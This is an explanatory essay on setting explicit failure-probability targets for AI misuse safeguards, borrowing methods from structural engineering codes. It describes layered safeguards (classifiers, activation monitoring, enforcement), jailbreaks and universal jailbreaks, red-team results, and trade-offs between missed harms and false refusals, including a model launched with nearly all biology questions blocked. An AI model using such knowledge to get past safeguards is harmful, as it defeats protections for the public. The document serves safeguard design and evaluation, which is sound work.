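# Setting explicit target failure probabilities for AI misuse safeguards

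## What a target failure probability is and what a misuse safeguard does

A target failure probability is the highest probability of failure allowed for a design over a stated period or number of uses. Structural engineers use such targets because no affordable building is certain to stand. Wind and snow vary from year to year, and the strength of timber or concrete varies from batch to batch. The committees that write structural codes therefore set an explicit limit on how often collapse may happen, rather than trying to rule it out.

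A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting dangerous help from an AI system, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's network. AI developers do not expect these safeguards to be perfect. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement on the return of its Claude Fable 5 model to general use, Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against users who try to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, contains much the same admission. Structural engineering has older and more exact terms for rare failures, so it is the easier place to begin.

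### Load, resistance and the reliability index

A load is anything a structure must bear, such as its own weight, furniture, people, wind, snow or an earthquake. Resistance is how much the structure can bear. The Australian Building Codes Board's *Structural Reliability Verification Method* (2019), a handbook for engineers whose product falls outside the standard rules, treats both as random variables, each with a mean and a spread. The structure is safe as long as resistance R exceeds load Q, or R − Q > 0.

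The point at which R − Q reaches zero is a limit state, beyond which a structure no longer meets its requirements. *Principles of limit state design*, a chapter in the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), sorts limit states into two categories. Ultimate limit states concern the maximum load a structure can carry, and exceeding one means rupture, overturning or buckling. Serviceability limit states concern normal use, which cracks, sagging or unpleasant vibration can disrupt. An ultimate failure is almost always irreversible, so the first occurrence counts, but some serviceability failures are reversible. A floor that shakes under a crowd is usable again when the crowd leaves, so its designer may decide to count a failure only when the shaking lasts too long or happens too often. The same floor can thus have one target for collapse and a looser one for loss of normal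 use, as in the figures in JCSS's *Target Reliability*.

A deterministic safety check compares one strength with one load and returns a pass or a fail. Reliability analysis, as JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles* describes it, puts an estimated probability of failure in its place. An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose that the strength of a beam has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, in any unit of force, and that the heaviest load it meets in a year has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that neither affects the other. The margin R − Q is then normal too. Its mean is 100 − 50 = 50. Variances add, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 8²) = √164, or about 12.8. The beam fails if the margin falls below zero, which lies 50/12.8 standard deviations under the mean. Engineers call that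 distance the reliability index, β:

β = (mean of R − mean of Q) / √(variance of R + variance of Q) = 50/√164 ≈ 3.9

P = Φ(−β) ≈ 0.00005, or about 5 in 100,000

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. JCSS's *Reliability* defines the index directly from the failure probability P, as β = −Φ⁻¹(P), so every failure probability has an index, however the engineer arrived at it. Setting a minimum β is therefore equivalent to setting a maximum failure probability. A probability of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a β of about 3.1, and 1 in a million to about 4.75.

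The failure probability depends on the spread as well as the averages. If the standard deviation of the beam's strength increases from 10 to 15 while the average stays the same, β drops to 2.9 and the failure probability rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, about 35 times higher than before.

The assumed shape of the curves matters too. The Australian handbook uses lognormal distributions, which are skewed and never fall below zero, and its formula is

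β = ln[(Rₘ/Qₘ) × √(C_Q/C_R)] / √ln(C_Q × C_R)

where Rₘ and Qₘ are the means and each C equals 1 plus the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean. With the original beam's means and standard deviations, this gives a β of about 3.7 and a failure probability of about 9 in 100,000, roughly double the first answer. Only observations from far out in the tails could settle which is closer to the truth, and such observations are rare by definition.

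For reasons like this, the Australian Building Codes Board warns that its index is only a benchmark and may not match how often structures actually fail. JCSS likewise treats its probabilities as degrees of belief, which are at best good estimates of actual failure rates. Its targets also apply to structures as designed and exclude failures caused by human error. A structural target is therefore better understood as a common standard for comparing designs than as a forecast of how often they will collapse.

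A target failure probability needs a reference period, the length of time it covers. Vrouwenvelder (2014) considers practically all statements about a structure's reliability meaningless without one. The beam's 5 in 100,000 is the chance of failure in one year, because the load used was the heaviest in a year. Over 50 years, the chance could reach about 1 in 400. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since a beam that has survived its first winters is less likely to be one of the weak ones.

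### The layers of a misuse safeguard

A large developer's safeguard has several layers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible arrangement for a hypothetical developer, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems resemble it.

Account checks happen before the user types anything. The hypothetical developer verifies identities so that someone who loses an account has trouble opening another. Checks can also sort users by trust. OpenAI gives vetted biology organisations and security specialists some help that it withholds from the public, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk.

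The request then goes to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks it if it looks dangerous. Running a careful classifier on every request takes a lot of computing, so developers often use two in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a first stage that needs little computing checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user unless the second stage agrees. On Fable 5, Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model.

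If the request gets through, the model itself may decline it, because developers train models to refuse certain kinds of help. This refusal works independently of any classifier. An output classifier then reads the answer, or, in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the question and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues merge the input and output checks into one classifier that follows the whole exchange while the model is writing. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. A suspicious pattern pauses the text until a separate check has decided whether the content is harmful.

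The last layer detects and responds to misuse after it has happened. A safeguards report by Anthropic lists slower, more powerful classifiers that recheck conversations for attacks the real-time ones missed. Users who repeatedly attempt misuse lose access. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on GPT-5, an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access to the model if it continues past a set period, usually seven days. The hypothetical developer also has staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities, and it retrains its models every 24 hours on newly found attacks.

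The layers' combined protection depends on whether they miss the same requests. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten (again invented figures) and their misses are independent, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If whatever fools one layer also fools the others, one in ten does. A developer therefore cannot work out the failure rate of the whole safeguard from tests of each layer alone. Structural engineers similarly distinguish component reliability from system reliability, and they ask whether the failure of one member brings down the rest. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike.

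### Two errors, two numbers

A request can be harmful or legitimate, and the safeguard can block it or let the model answer. That makes four outcomes, two of them errors.

| | Safeguard blocks | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | Missed harm |
| **Legitimate request** | False refusal | Correct answer |

A missed harm, or false negative, is a harmful request that the safeguards fail to stop. A false refusal, or false positive, is a legitimate request that they block or send to a weaker model.

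Some missed harms are oversights, and others come from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a single behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons, so an attacker who has found one can keep asking. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on a majority of a set of target questions, whereas Clymer and colleagues describe a stricter standard, a recipe that turns any question into one the model answers as though it had no safeguards. A system could therefore have a universal jailbreak under the first definition but none under the second.

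None of the obvious single figures adequately summarizes how well a safeguard works. Overall accuracy is the worst of them. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A safeguard that never blocks anything is right 99.99% of the time. One that catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate requests is right only about 95% of the time, so accuracy ranks it below no safeguard at all. The share of harmful requests missed has the opposite problem, since a safeguard that blocks every request gets a perfect score even though it also refuses all the legitimate ones.

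Test results for real models fall between the extremes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave two of OpenAI's safeguarded models a set of requests that it had marked in advance for refusal, along with a set of benign ones. OpenAI published the results as shares correctly refused and correctly allowed. Turned round into errors, they look like this:

| Safeguard | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests refused |
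|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0% | 100% |
| Answer everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

Astra missed about half as many harmful requests as its predecessor and refused nearly five times as many legitimate ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, which these figures do not measure. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals. In its earlier assessment of Sol, it noted that answers that were not refusals varied a good deal in how risky they were, so a 17.1% miss rate on this test does not mean that 17.1% of the requests produced dangerous help.

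Anthropic deliberately came close to the first row of the table when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It used a wide safety margin, meaning that the classifier deliberately blocked some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones got through. In August it retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic gave no matching figure for missed harm and said only that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content, so readers can't tell whether missed harm increased, or by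 how much.

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one of the two errors and increases the other, while a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both. A developer has to measure both errors to tell which has happened. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they compared an older safeguard with a newer one. They set each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then paid a red team to attack them. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the newer, a little under half the rate. If the newer system had also refused more ordinary conversations, the comparison would have shown very little. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no single technique drew out answers to all eight target questions as detailed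 as an unprotected model's. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests the system correctly flagged, so false refusals made up at most that share of traffic.

OpenAI also acknowledges the second error, false refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the model's release, warns that the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems. Users know from such a warning that false refusals will happen, but they would need a stated limit to know how many to put up with before the developer has to change something.

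Could developers declare limits for both errors, as a structural code does for collapse and loss of normal use? And what would let an outsider tell whether a developer had kept to those limits? Safeguards differ from structures in two ways that affect the answer. Attackers, unlike wind, adapt to the defences they meet. There are also few known cases from which to estimate how often a safeguard lets serious harm through.

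## How structural codes choose and justify their numbers

Structural codes contained no formal reliability targets before 1970. Researchers worked out candidate values over the next 15 years, and codes began to include them after about 1985, according to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (2023). *Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008) lists three ways a committee can set a target: match the reliability of past designs, find the safety level with the lowest total cost, or start from a limit on risk to human life. Each approach needs different evidence, so anyone setting a comparable target for an AI safeguard has to ask which kind is available.

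### Matching designs that society has accepted

To calibrate a new code, a committee takes typical designs that the old code allows, computes the reliability index of each, and uses the average as the target. Engineers calibrated the original load combinations in ASCE 7, the American load standard, to match the reliability of buildings in service several decades ago, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* The reliability of those buildings under their own weight and the weight of their contents became the benchmark for every other load except earthquakes. A building designed today should therefore be about as likely to fail as one from 30 or 40 years ago.

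Railways have enough accidents to set safety limits from the accident record. Sykora, Holicky and colleagues (2018), in *Human safety criteria for risk-based structural design*, describe a study in which researchers assumed that the safety of western European railways over the previous two or three decades was acceptable. Using Italian, Austrian and German records, they set a limit of one accident with 1 to 10 deaths per billion train-kilometres. The limit was ten times stricter for accidents with 11 to 100 deaths and a hundred times stricter for those with more than 100. A 50-kilometre tunnel with 200 trains a day has 3.65 million train-kilometres a year, so the first limit allows one such accident in roughly 300 years. Because the limit is set per train-kilometre, it allows more accidents in a busier tunnel. Similarly, a limit set per request to an AI model would allow more safeguard failures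 as the number of requests grew.

Sound buildings collapse too rarely for building codes to rely on observed failure rates, so the codes rely on computed reliabilities, which vary widely between designs. The Eurocodes, the common European structural standards, aim for a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, computed the index for 810 design situations covering different materials, failure modes and loads. Under the most cautious of the three load rules that countries can choose from, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 8 failures in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* puts the average somewhat above the target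 and finds a similarly wide scatter.

Köhler and colleagues also showed that giving wind, snow and floor loads their own multipliers would reduce the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24 while keeping the average about the same. The Eurocode committees have been reluctant to make the change. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’*, quotes three reasons from a European Commission report: doubts about the theory, no sign of trouble in the track record, and possibly large economic effects. Only the first concerns whether the new numbers are right, since the other two are reasons to leave a working code alone.

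### Balancing the cost of safety against the cost of failure

Extra material makes a structure safer but more expensive. JCSS derived its targets by optimisation, which means finding the point beyond which more safety would cost more than it saves. A simplified version of the derivation can be written in a few lines.

Suppose that each tenfold cut in the annual failure probability costs c, that a failure costs H, and that the discount rate is r a year. A structure with annual failure probability p loses pH a year on average, and a loss of that size every year, for ever, has a present value of pH/r. Getting from some starting probability p₀ down to p costs c·log₁₀(p₀/p). The total is

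T(p) = c·log₁₀(p₀/p) + pH/r

Its minimum lies where the slope is zero, −c/(2.303p) + H/r = 0, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. The best probability is therefore

p* = c·r / (2.303·H)

In an invented example, c is 1% of the construction cost, H is 5 times the construction cost, and r is 3%. Then p* = (0.01 × 0.03)/(2.303 × 5), or about 2.6 in 100,000 a year, which corresponds to a β of about 4.05. The table shows the costs at probabilities above and below p*, as percentages of the construction cost, with 1 in 1,000 as the starting point.

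| Annual failure probability | Spent on extra safety | Expected failure losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2.6 in 100,000 (p*) | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a million | 3% | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The curve is flat near the minimum and rises faster when the target is too lax than when it is too strict. A target ten times too strict would waste about 0.6% of the construction cost, while one ten times too lax would waste about 2.9%. A committee unsure of its inputs therefore has an economic reason to err towards safety, even without counting loss of life.

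Vrouwenvelder gives a formula of the same form, with a number of years in place of 1/r. Köhler's *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (2020) gives a fuller version, which adds the cost of rebuilding to H and an obsolescence rate to r. Owners demolish or replace many structures long before they fail, which leaves less time for spending on safety to recover its cost. If 2% of structures become obsolete each year, r in the example rises from 3% to 5%, and p* rises to 4.3 in 100,000.

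Köhler also points out that the optimum depends only on how quickly the failure probability falls as the design gets stronger. Suppose builders' errors cause some collapses however thick the beams are. Those collapses raise the true failure rate, but they don't affect the best thickness, because thicker beams would not prevent them. This gives a reason for JCSS's decision to exclude human error from its targets, which could otherwise look like an evasion.

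The JCSS targets for ultimate limit states all apply to a one-year reference period. The committee calls them tentative. It based them on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures and reports that they are compatible with calibration studies.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | β 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | β 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
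| Normal | β 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | **β 4.2 (1 in 100,000)** | β 4.4 (5 in a million) |
| Small | β 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β 4.4 (5 in a million) | β 4.7 (1 in a million) |

Failure typically has minor consequences for farm buildings and masts, moderate ones for offices and apartment blocks, and large ones for hospitals, theatres and main bridges. The value in bold, 1 in 100,000, is for the most common design situation and is a little over two and a half times as strict as the worked example's optimum.

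That comparison makes the example look better than it should. JCSS classes consequences by the ratio of total cost (construction plus direct failure costs) to construction cost. In the example the ratio is 6, which falls in the class of large consequences (5 to 10), where the target is 5 in a million. The example would reach that figure only if a tenfold cut in failure probability cost about 0.2% of the construction cost instead of 1%. The result depends heavily on this relative cost of safety, for which the JCSS table offers little more than the labels "large", "normal" and "small". Köhler complains that without a clear definition of it, any choice from the table remains ambiguous.

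### Why costly safety lowers the target

The permitted failure probability falls a hundredfold down the "moderate" column of the JCSS table, as safety gets cheaper, but only twentyfold along the "normal" row, as consequences get worse. The safety target thus depends on the cost of prevention at least as much as on the harm. This follows from p*, in which c and H have equal and opposite effects. If each tenfold cut in failure probability costs ten times as much, the best failure probability is ten times higher.

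JCSS recommends lower reliability targets for existing structures because strengthening a finished building usually costs far more than adding steel at the design stage. It also allows lower targets for structures that will stand for less than about ten years.

Uncertainty also affects the target, because it raises the cost of making a structure safer. JCSS advises a lower reliability class when the load or the strength has a standard deviation above 40% of its mean, as in many earthquake and accident situations, and a higher class when both are below 10%. Under the lognormal formula in the Australian handbook, cutting the failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 requires a structure about 8% stronger if both standard deviations are 10% of the mean, but about 35% stronger if both are 40%.

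STRUCTURE magazine reports that the American standard ASCE 7-22 aims for a 1% chance of collapse from earthquakes in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. For other loads, such as wind and snow, the target for a member of a Risk Category III building, such as a school, is a 1.25 in 100,000 chance of failure a year if that failure would not lead to widespread damage. The standard therefore permits earthquake collapse about 16 times as often as the failure of a single member under wind or snow, although collapse is worse.

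A high cost of safety is a weak reason to accept more risk when failure would be disastrous. JCSS regards the consequences as extreme when failure would cost more than about nine times as much as construction and that cost is also large in absolute terms. It then recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built at all.

The formula for p* cannot show that a structure should not be built, because it takes the decision to build for granted. At the optimum, the expected loss from failure always has a present value of c/2.303, or 0.43% of the construction cost in the example, however large H is, because p* falls in proportion as failure becomes more expensive. This assumes that the designer can keep buying tenfold cuts in the failure probability at the same price. Suppose instead that human error keeps that probability from falling below 1 in a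 million a year, and that failure would cost 100,000 times as much as the structure. The expected loss is then 0.000001 × 100,000/0.03, or about 3.3 times the construction cost, and adding steel cannot reduce it. The project is worth building only if its benefits exceed that loss and the construction cost together.

ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (ISO 2394, 2015) likewise requires special adaptation where consequences could be extreme, such as for nuclear plants. Safeguards that stop AI models from helping with biological weapons seem much closer to nuclear plants than to office buildings. In such cases, a developer would have to justify releasing the model at all before it could look up or calculate a target.

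### A floor for life safety

An economically optimal design can be unsafe if the calculation leaves out the risk to occupants. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, note that the JCSS targets come from monetary optimisation and so do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. The current ISO 2394 therefore combines them with minimum reliabilities that designs must meet for life safety.

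One kind of minimum safety requirement limits each person's risk of death. Sykora and colleagues give one in a million a year as a typical limit, to be met whatever the cost. Engineers turn this limit into a target failure probability by dividing it by the chance that a person dies if the structure fails. If a collapse has a one in ten chance of killing a given occupant, the building may fail at most once in 100,000 years on average. Vrouwenvelder warns that the chance of dying in a failure is hard to assess, and that the limit tends to vary with how voluntary the risk is and what safety costs.

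Other limits cover accidents that kill many people at once. They take the form F ≤ a·N⁻ᵏ, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents with more than N deaths. If k is 1, accidents with more than 100 deaths must be ten times rarer than those with more than 10. If k is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which gives large disasters more weight than their death tolls alone would. Sykora and colleagues found that several published limits differed by more than a factor of 100. They attribute this to what each limit covers, since some apply to a large group of structures and others to one building or one part of a bridge. A limit for all of a country's bridges therefore cannot be used as the limit for each bridge.

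ISO 2394 takes a third approach, which asks how much a society can afford to spend to save a life. Its basis is the Life Quality Index, an indicator that combines national income per head, life expectancy and the balance between work and leisure. In its simplest form, the index is

L = Gᵠ·E

where G is income per head, E is life expectancy, and q depends on the share of time that people spend working. A safety measure reduces the income left for other things and lengthens the average life. It is worth having as long as L does not fall, which means that the proportional loss of income must be no more than 1/q times the proportional gain in life expectancy. With an invented q of 0.2, a measure that lengthened life by 0.1% would justify giving up at most 0.5% of income.

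From this, economists and engineers derive society's willingness to pay per life saved. The ISO figures that Köhler reproduces, which use 2008 incomes and a 3% interest rate, are about $3.5 million for Norway, $2.8 million for the United States and $48,000 for Mali, adjusted for purchasing power. The floor then follows from the same reasoning as p*, with the failure cost H replaced by the expected number of deaths N times the willingness to pay S:

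p_max = c·r / (2.303·S·N)

Suppose the building in the example costs $10 million, so c is $100,000 and H is $50 million, and that a failure would kill five people on average. With S at $3 million, p_max is about 8.7 in 100,000 a year. The economic optimum of 2.6 in 100,000 is already safer, so the floor changes nothing. But a private owner who counts only $10 million of losses and wants an 8% return would choose a failure probability of 35 in 100,000, which the floor would rule out. Köhler insists on using society's interest rate for the floor, even when a private owner makes the decision, because private rates are usually higher and may give no weight to future generations.

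Sykora and colleagues applied the ISO criterion with a willingness to pay of 5.1 million Swiss francs and ten expected deaths. The minimum one-year β falls as the relative cost of saving lives rises. It is 4.2 at low cost, about 0.5 lower than that at medium cost, and more than 1 lower at high cost.

### Three codes, three answers

The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis for all the others, has a simpler scheme. *Reliability required for heritage structures* (Holický, 2017) gives the EN 1990 targets as follows.

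| Consequences of failure | Examples | One-year β | 50-year β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Farm buildings | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Medium | Homes and offices | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| High | Bridges and public buildings | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The two columns express the same targets over different periods. An index of 3.8 allows about 7 failures in 100,000 over 50 years, and 4.7 allows about 1.3 in a million each year, or nearly the same total over 50 years. An engineer who applied 3.8 to a single year would build a structure about 50 times more likely to fail than the code intends.

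EN 1990:2023 succeeds this edition, but the change is gradual. BSI, the British standards body, will not withdraw the first-generation Eurocodes until 30 March 2028, and until then they normally still apply in the United Kingdom. According to Formichi, who chairs the responsible European subcommittee, 3.8 is still the central reference value, and national authorities still set the target. The new edition adds one class above the old three and one below. The current edition of ISO 2394 is the fourth, from 2015, which ISO confirmed in May 2026.

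The American Society of Civil Engineers publishes ASCE 7-22, the load standard adopted nationally in the United States. Its targets depend on a building's risk category, from I for minor structures to IV for essential ones such as hospitals, and on how the building would fail. They are stricter if failure would be sudden, because a structure that sags visibly before it breaks gives people time to get out. They are also stricter if failure would spread from one member to much of the building, and strictest if both apply. Nordic code writers made a similar distinction in 1978, setting stricter targets for brittle failure than for ductile failure.

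For an ordinary building in Risk Category II whose members would bend before breaking, STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* gives the ASCE target as a β of 3.0 and an annual failure probability of 3 in 100,000. These match only if they cover different periods. An index of 3.0 means about 1.35 in 1,000, which is roughly what 3 in 100,000 a year adds up to over 50 years. On a common yearly scale, the targets for an ordinary building are:

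| Source | Annual failure probability |
|---|---|
| EN 1990 (2002) | about 1.3 in a million |
| JCSS, normal cost of safety | about 1 in 100,000 |
| ASCE 7-22, Risk Category II, gradual failure that does not spread | about 3 in 100,000 |

The ASCE and JCSS figures count different kinds of failure, so they don't show that American offices are 23 times as dangerous as European ones. The ASCE figure counts the failure of any one member. STRUCTURE magazine describes this measure as first yield, the point at which steel begins to stretch permanently, which a building can survive. The JCSS figure refers to the whole structure or its dominant way of failing. The codes also make different assumptions about how loads and strengths vary, and as the beam example showed, the choice of curve alone can double a computed probability.

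The European one-year target is also stricter than the 50-year one. Converting a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years into 4.7 over one year assumes that failures in different years are independent, but a beam's strength stays much the same from year to year. A design that just meets the 50-year target can therefore miss the one-year target, and the study of the reliability implicit in the Eurocodes finds the annual requirement conservative.

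The targets differ partly because the codes disagree about which factors should count. EN 1990 lists the cost of safety and public aversion to failure as relevant factors, but Köhler observes in the lecture notes *Calibration* (2020) that the 2002 edition then classifies structures by consequences alone. JCSS includes cost explicitly. Holický calls the published targets inconsistent both in their values and in the criteria for choosing among them, and Formichi, Landi and Croce report in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025) that the European targets were still under debate. A number from one code means little to users of another unless they also know the event, the period and the method of calculation.

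### Objections and replies

Köhler answers the common objection to putting a price on life by explaining that willingness to pay is derived from very small changes in the probability that somebody, not yet identified, will die. It is not the value of any person's life, which no sum of money can express. Money spent on one beam is also unavailable for hospitals or safer roads, so refusing to name a price only hides the choice. JCSS suggests choosing the target so that the cost per life saved is acceptable, for example in line with that of similar systems. Swiss engineers do something similar for road tunnels. Schubert (2023), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria*, reports that they use a standard figure of 6.9 million francs per life saved to judge whether better ventilation or more closely spaced exits are worth the money.

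These replies answer the charge that the method is callous better than the charge that it is unequal. Köhler's figures imply spending some 70 times as much to save a life in Norway as in Mali. He describes them as what a country is able to pay, and a poor country that copied Norwegian targets might have to build fewer clinics. But this argument is persuasive only where the people at risk and the people who pay live in the same economy. A widely available AI model could help someone in one country harm people in another, and it is not obvious whose willingness to pay would then apply. The method can also be unequal within a country. Sykora and colleagues note that the Life Quality Index lets risk vary among the people affected, which some may consider unethical. A separate limit on individual risk would meet that objection, but it would sometimes require measures that save few lives for the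 money.

Calibration can be criticised as circular, because new buildings count as safe enough if they match past ones, which count as safe enough because society accepted them. Optimisation is partly open to the same criticism. Failure costs are so hard to estimate that Köhler suggests inferring them from existing codes, assuming that current practice is optimal on average. He calls this assumption strong but reasonable, since present safety levels do not stop people from building what they need and the public seems to accept the remaining risk.

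Köhler and colleagues point out that countries have used three different Eurocode load rules for about 20 years, and that nobody has reported more failures under the weaker ones. This record is good evidence that none of the rules is disastrous, but weak evidence that any of them is optimal, because a difference in failure rates would be hard to detect. The average reliability index is 3.74 under the strictest rule and 3.48 under the weakest. Taken at face value, these values imply about 40 and 100 failures per million members over 20 years, and investigators would have to pick out that difference among failures caused by human error.

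A better defence of calibration is that it is robust to errors in the model. If the engineers' model overstates the strength of concrete, it does so for both the old code and the new one, so the error largely cancels when they compare the two. With an absolute target, the error remains. Köhler even calls it a misconception to treat reliability as a property of the structure rather than of the analysis. He would prefer to choose design rules directly for the lowest expected cost, without first setting a reliability target. That would remove the circularity only if somebody could estimate the costs independently.

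Developers can't even use the circular method of deriving target failure probabilities for misuse safeguards from existing practice, because the designs change within months and the public hasn't lived with the results long enough to decide whether they are acceptable.

Sources differ on who may accept a risk on behalf of others. Köhler argues that code committees represent society and should try to reflect its preferences, and that a private decision-maker must show that its choice does not override them. Sykora and colleagues say that owners and public authorities can weigh costs and benefits, but that society should set the limits for human safety. Schubert adds two legal constraints on public bodies. Equality before the law requires them to treat similar cases similarly, and proportionality forbids them from demanding safety measures out of all proportion to the risk. For example, a new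 escape tunnel may be reasonable for a road with 100,000 vehicles a day but not for one with 2,000.

These principles are sound, but a committee may not follow them. Vrouwenvelder observes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that most structural codes do not deal directly with risk acceptance. Committees roughly assess the consequences of failure, choose a reasonable reliability level and convert it into partial factors, the multipliers that designers use. A member of the public who reads the code sees these multipliers but not the decision about risk behind them.

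ASCE 7-22 introduced tornado loads, but only for Risk Categories III and IV, which leaves out most homes, shops and factories. News reports described the restriction as a compromise with a building industry worried about costs. According to the STRUCTURE magazine article, a committee member said that the reports had misquoted people and that the restriction followed a study showing that tornado loads would govern the design only in those two categories. Either explanation could produce the same rule, so an outsider would need to see the study, the target and the costs the committee had weighed to tell which was correct.

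## How codes turn a target into design rules and check them

Most structural engineers never compute a failure probability. According to Köhler, the method depends on the structure. For an exceptional structure, such as a nuclear plant, engineers weigh risks, costs and benefits directly. If only the uncertainties are unusual, they compute a failure probability and compare it with the target. For ordinary buildings, they follow fixed rules about loads and strengths, which the code committee has tuned so that designs come close to the target. Committees use the two more demanding methods to check and adjust these rules.

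### From a reliability index to an inequality

The committee first divides the target between load and strength. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of design, does this with two fixed weights, 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for load effects (the forces that loads produce in a member). With a target β of 3.8, it sets the design strength R_d so low that the real strength will probably be higher:

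P(R ≤ R_d) = Φ(−0.8 × 3.8) = Φ(−3.04) ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%

It sets the design load effect E_d so high that the real one will probably be lower:

P(E > E_d) = Φ(−0.7 × 3.8) = Φ(−2.66) ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4%

The engineer then only has to show that E_d does not exceed R_d. A structure that just passes can fail only if its strength falls below R_d or its load effect rises above E_d. Either one alone is usually not enough to cause failure. An unusually weak beam, for example, still holds up under an average load. The chance of failure is therefore about 7 in 100,000, much smaller than the chance of either event.

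When load and strength are both normally distributed, the exact weight for each is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the margin between them. For the invented beam, the weights are 10/12.8 = 0.78 and 8/12.8 = 0.62, so the fixed weights are slightly cautious. The table shows the procedure applied to that beam, with a target of 3.8 for the one year its load figures cover.

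| | Strength | Load effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 8 |
| Characteristic value | 83.6 (5% of beams are weaker) | 66.4 (2% of years bring more) |
| Design value | 100 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 10 = 69.6 | 50 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 8 = 71.3 |
| Partial factor | 83.6/69.6 = 1.20 | 71.3/66.4 = 1.07 |

A characteristic value is a cautious figure that engineers can look up in a standard or on a map. They apply a partial factor to it to get the design value. For this beam, an engineer would multiply the characteristic load of 66.4 by 1.07 to get 71, and divide the characteristic strength of 83.6 by 1.20 to get 70. The engineer would reject the beam because the design load exceeds the design strength, even though the beam's reliability index of 3.9 is better than the target. The beam would need to be about 2% stronger to pass.

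That 2% comes from using fixed weights, which let specialists in steel and specialists in wind set their factors separately. With exact weights, the design strength of a beam would depend on how variable its load was. EN 1990 allows fixed weights as long as neither the standard deviation of the load nor that of the resistance is very much larger than the other. Separating the two is also easier because wind doesn't depend on the strength of the beam. Attackers, however, choose their requests according to what an AI safeguard misses, so a developer could not separate load from resistance as neatly.

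Real partial factors also cover errors in the engineer's own models, so they tend to be larger than the beam's. In the Eurocodes the usual values are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. A common form of the check is

1.35G + 1.5Q₁ + 1.5ψ₀Q₂ ≤ R_k/γ_M

where G is the effect of the permanent load, Q₁ that of the leading variable load and Q₂ that of a second variable load. R_k is the characteristic strength and γ_M the partial factor for the material. The factor ψ₀ reduces the second load because the strongest wind rarely arrives when the floors are fullest. EN 1990 recommends 0.7 for office floors and 0.6 for wind.

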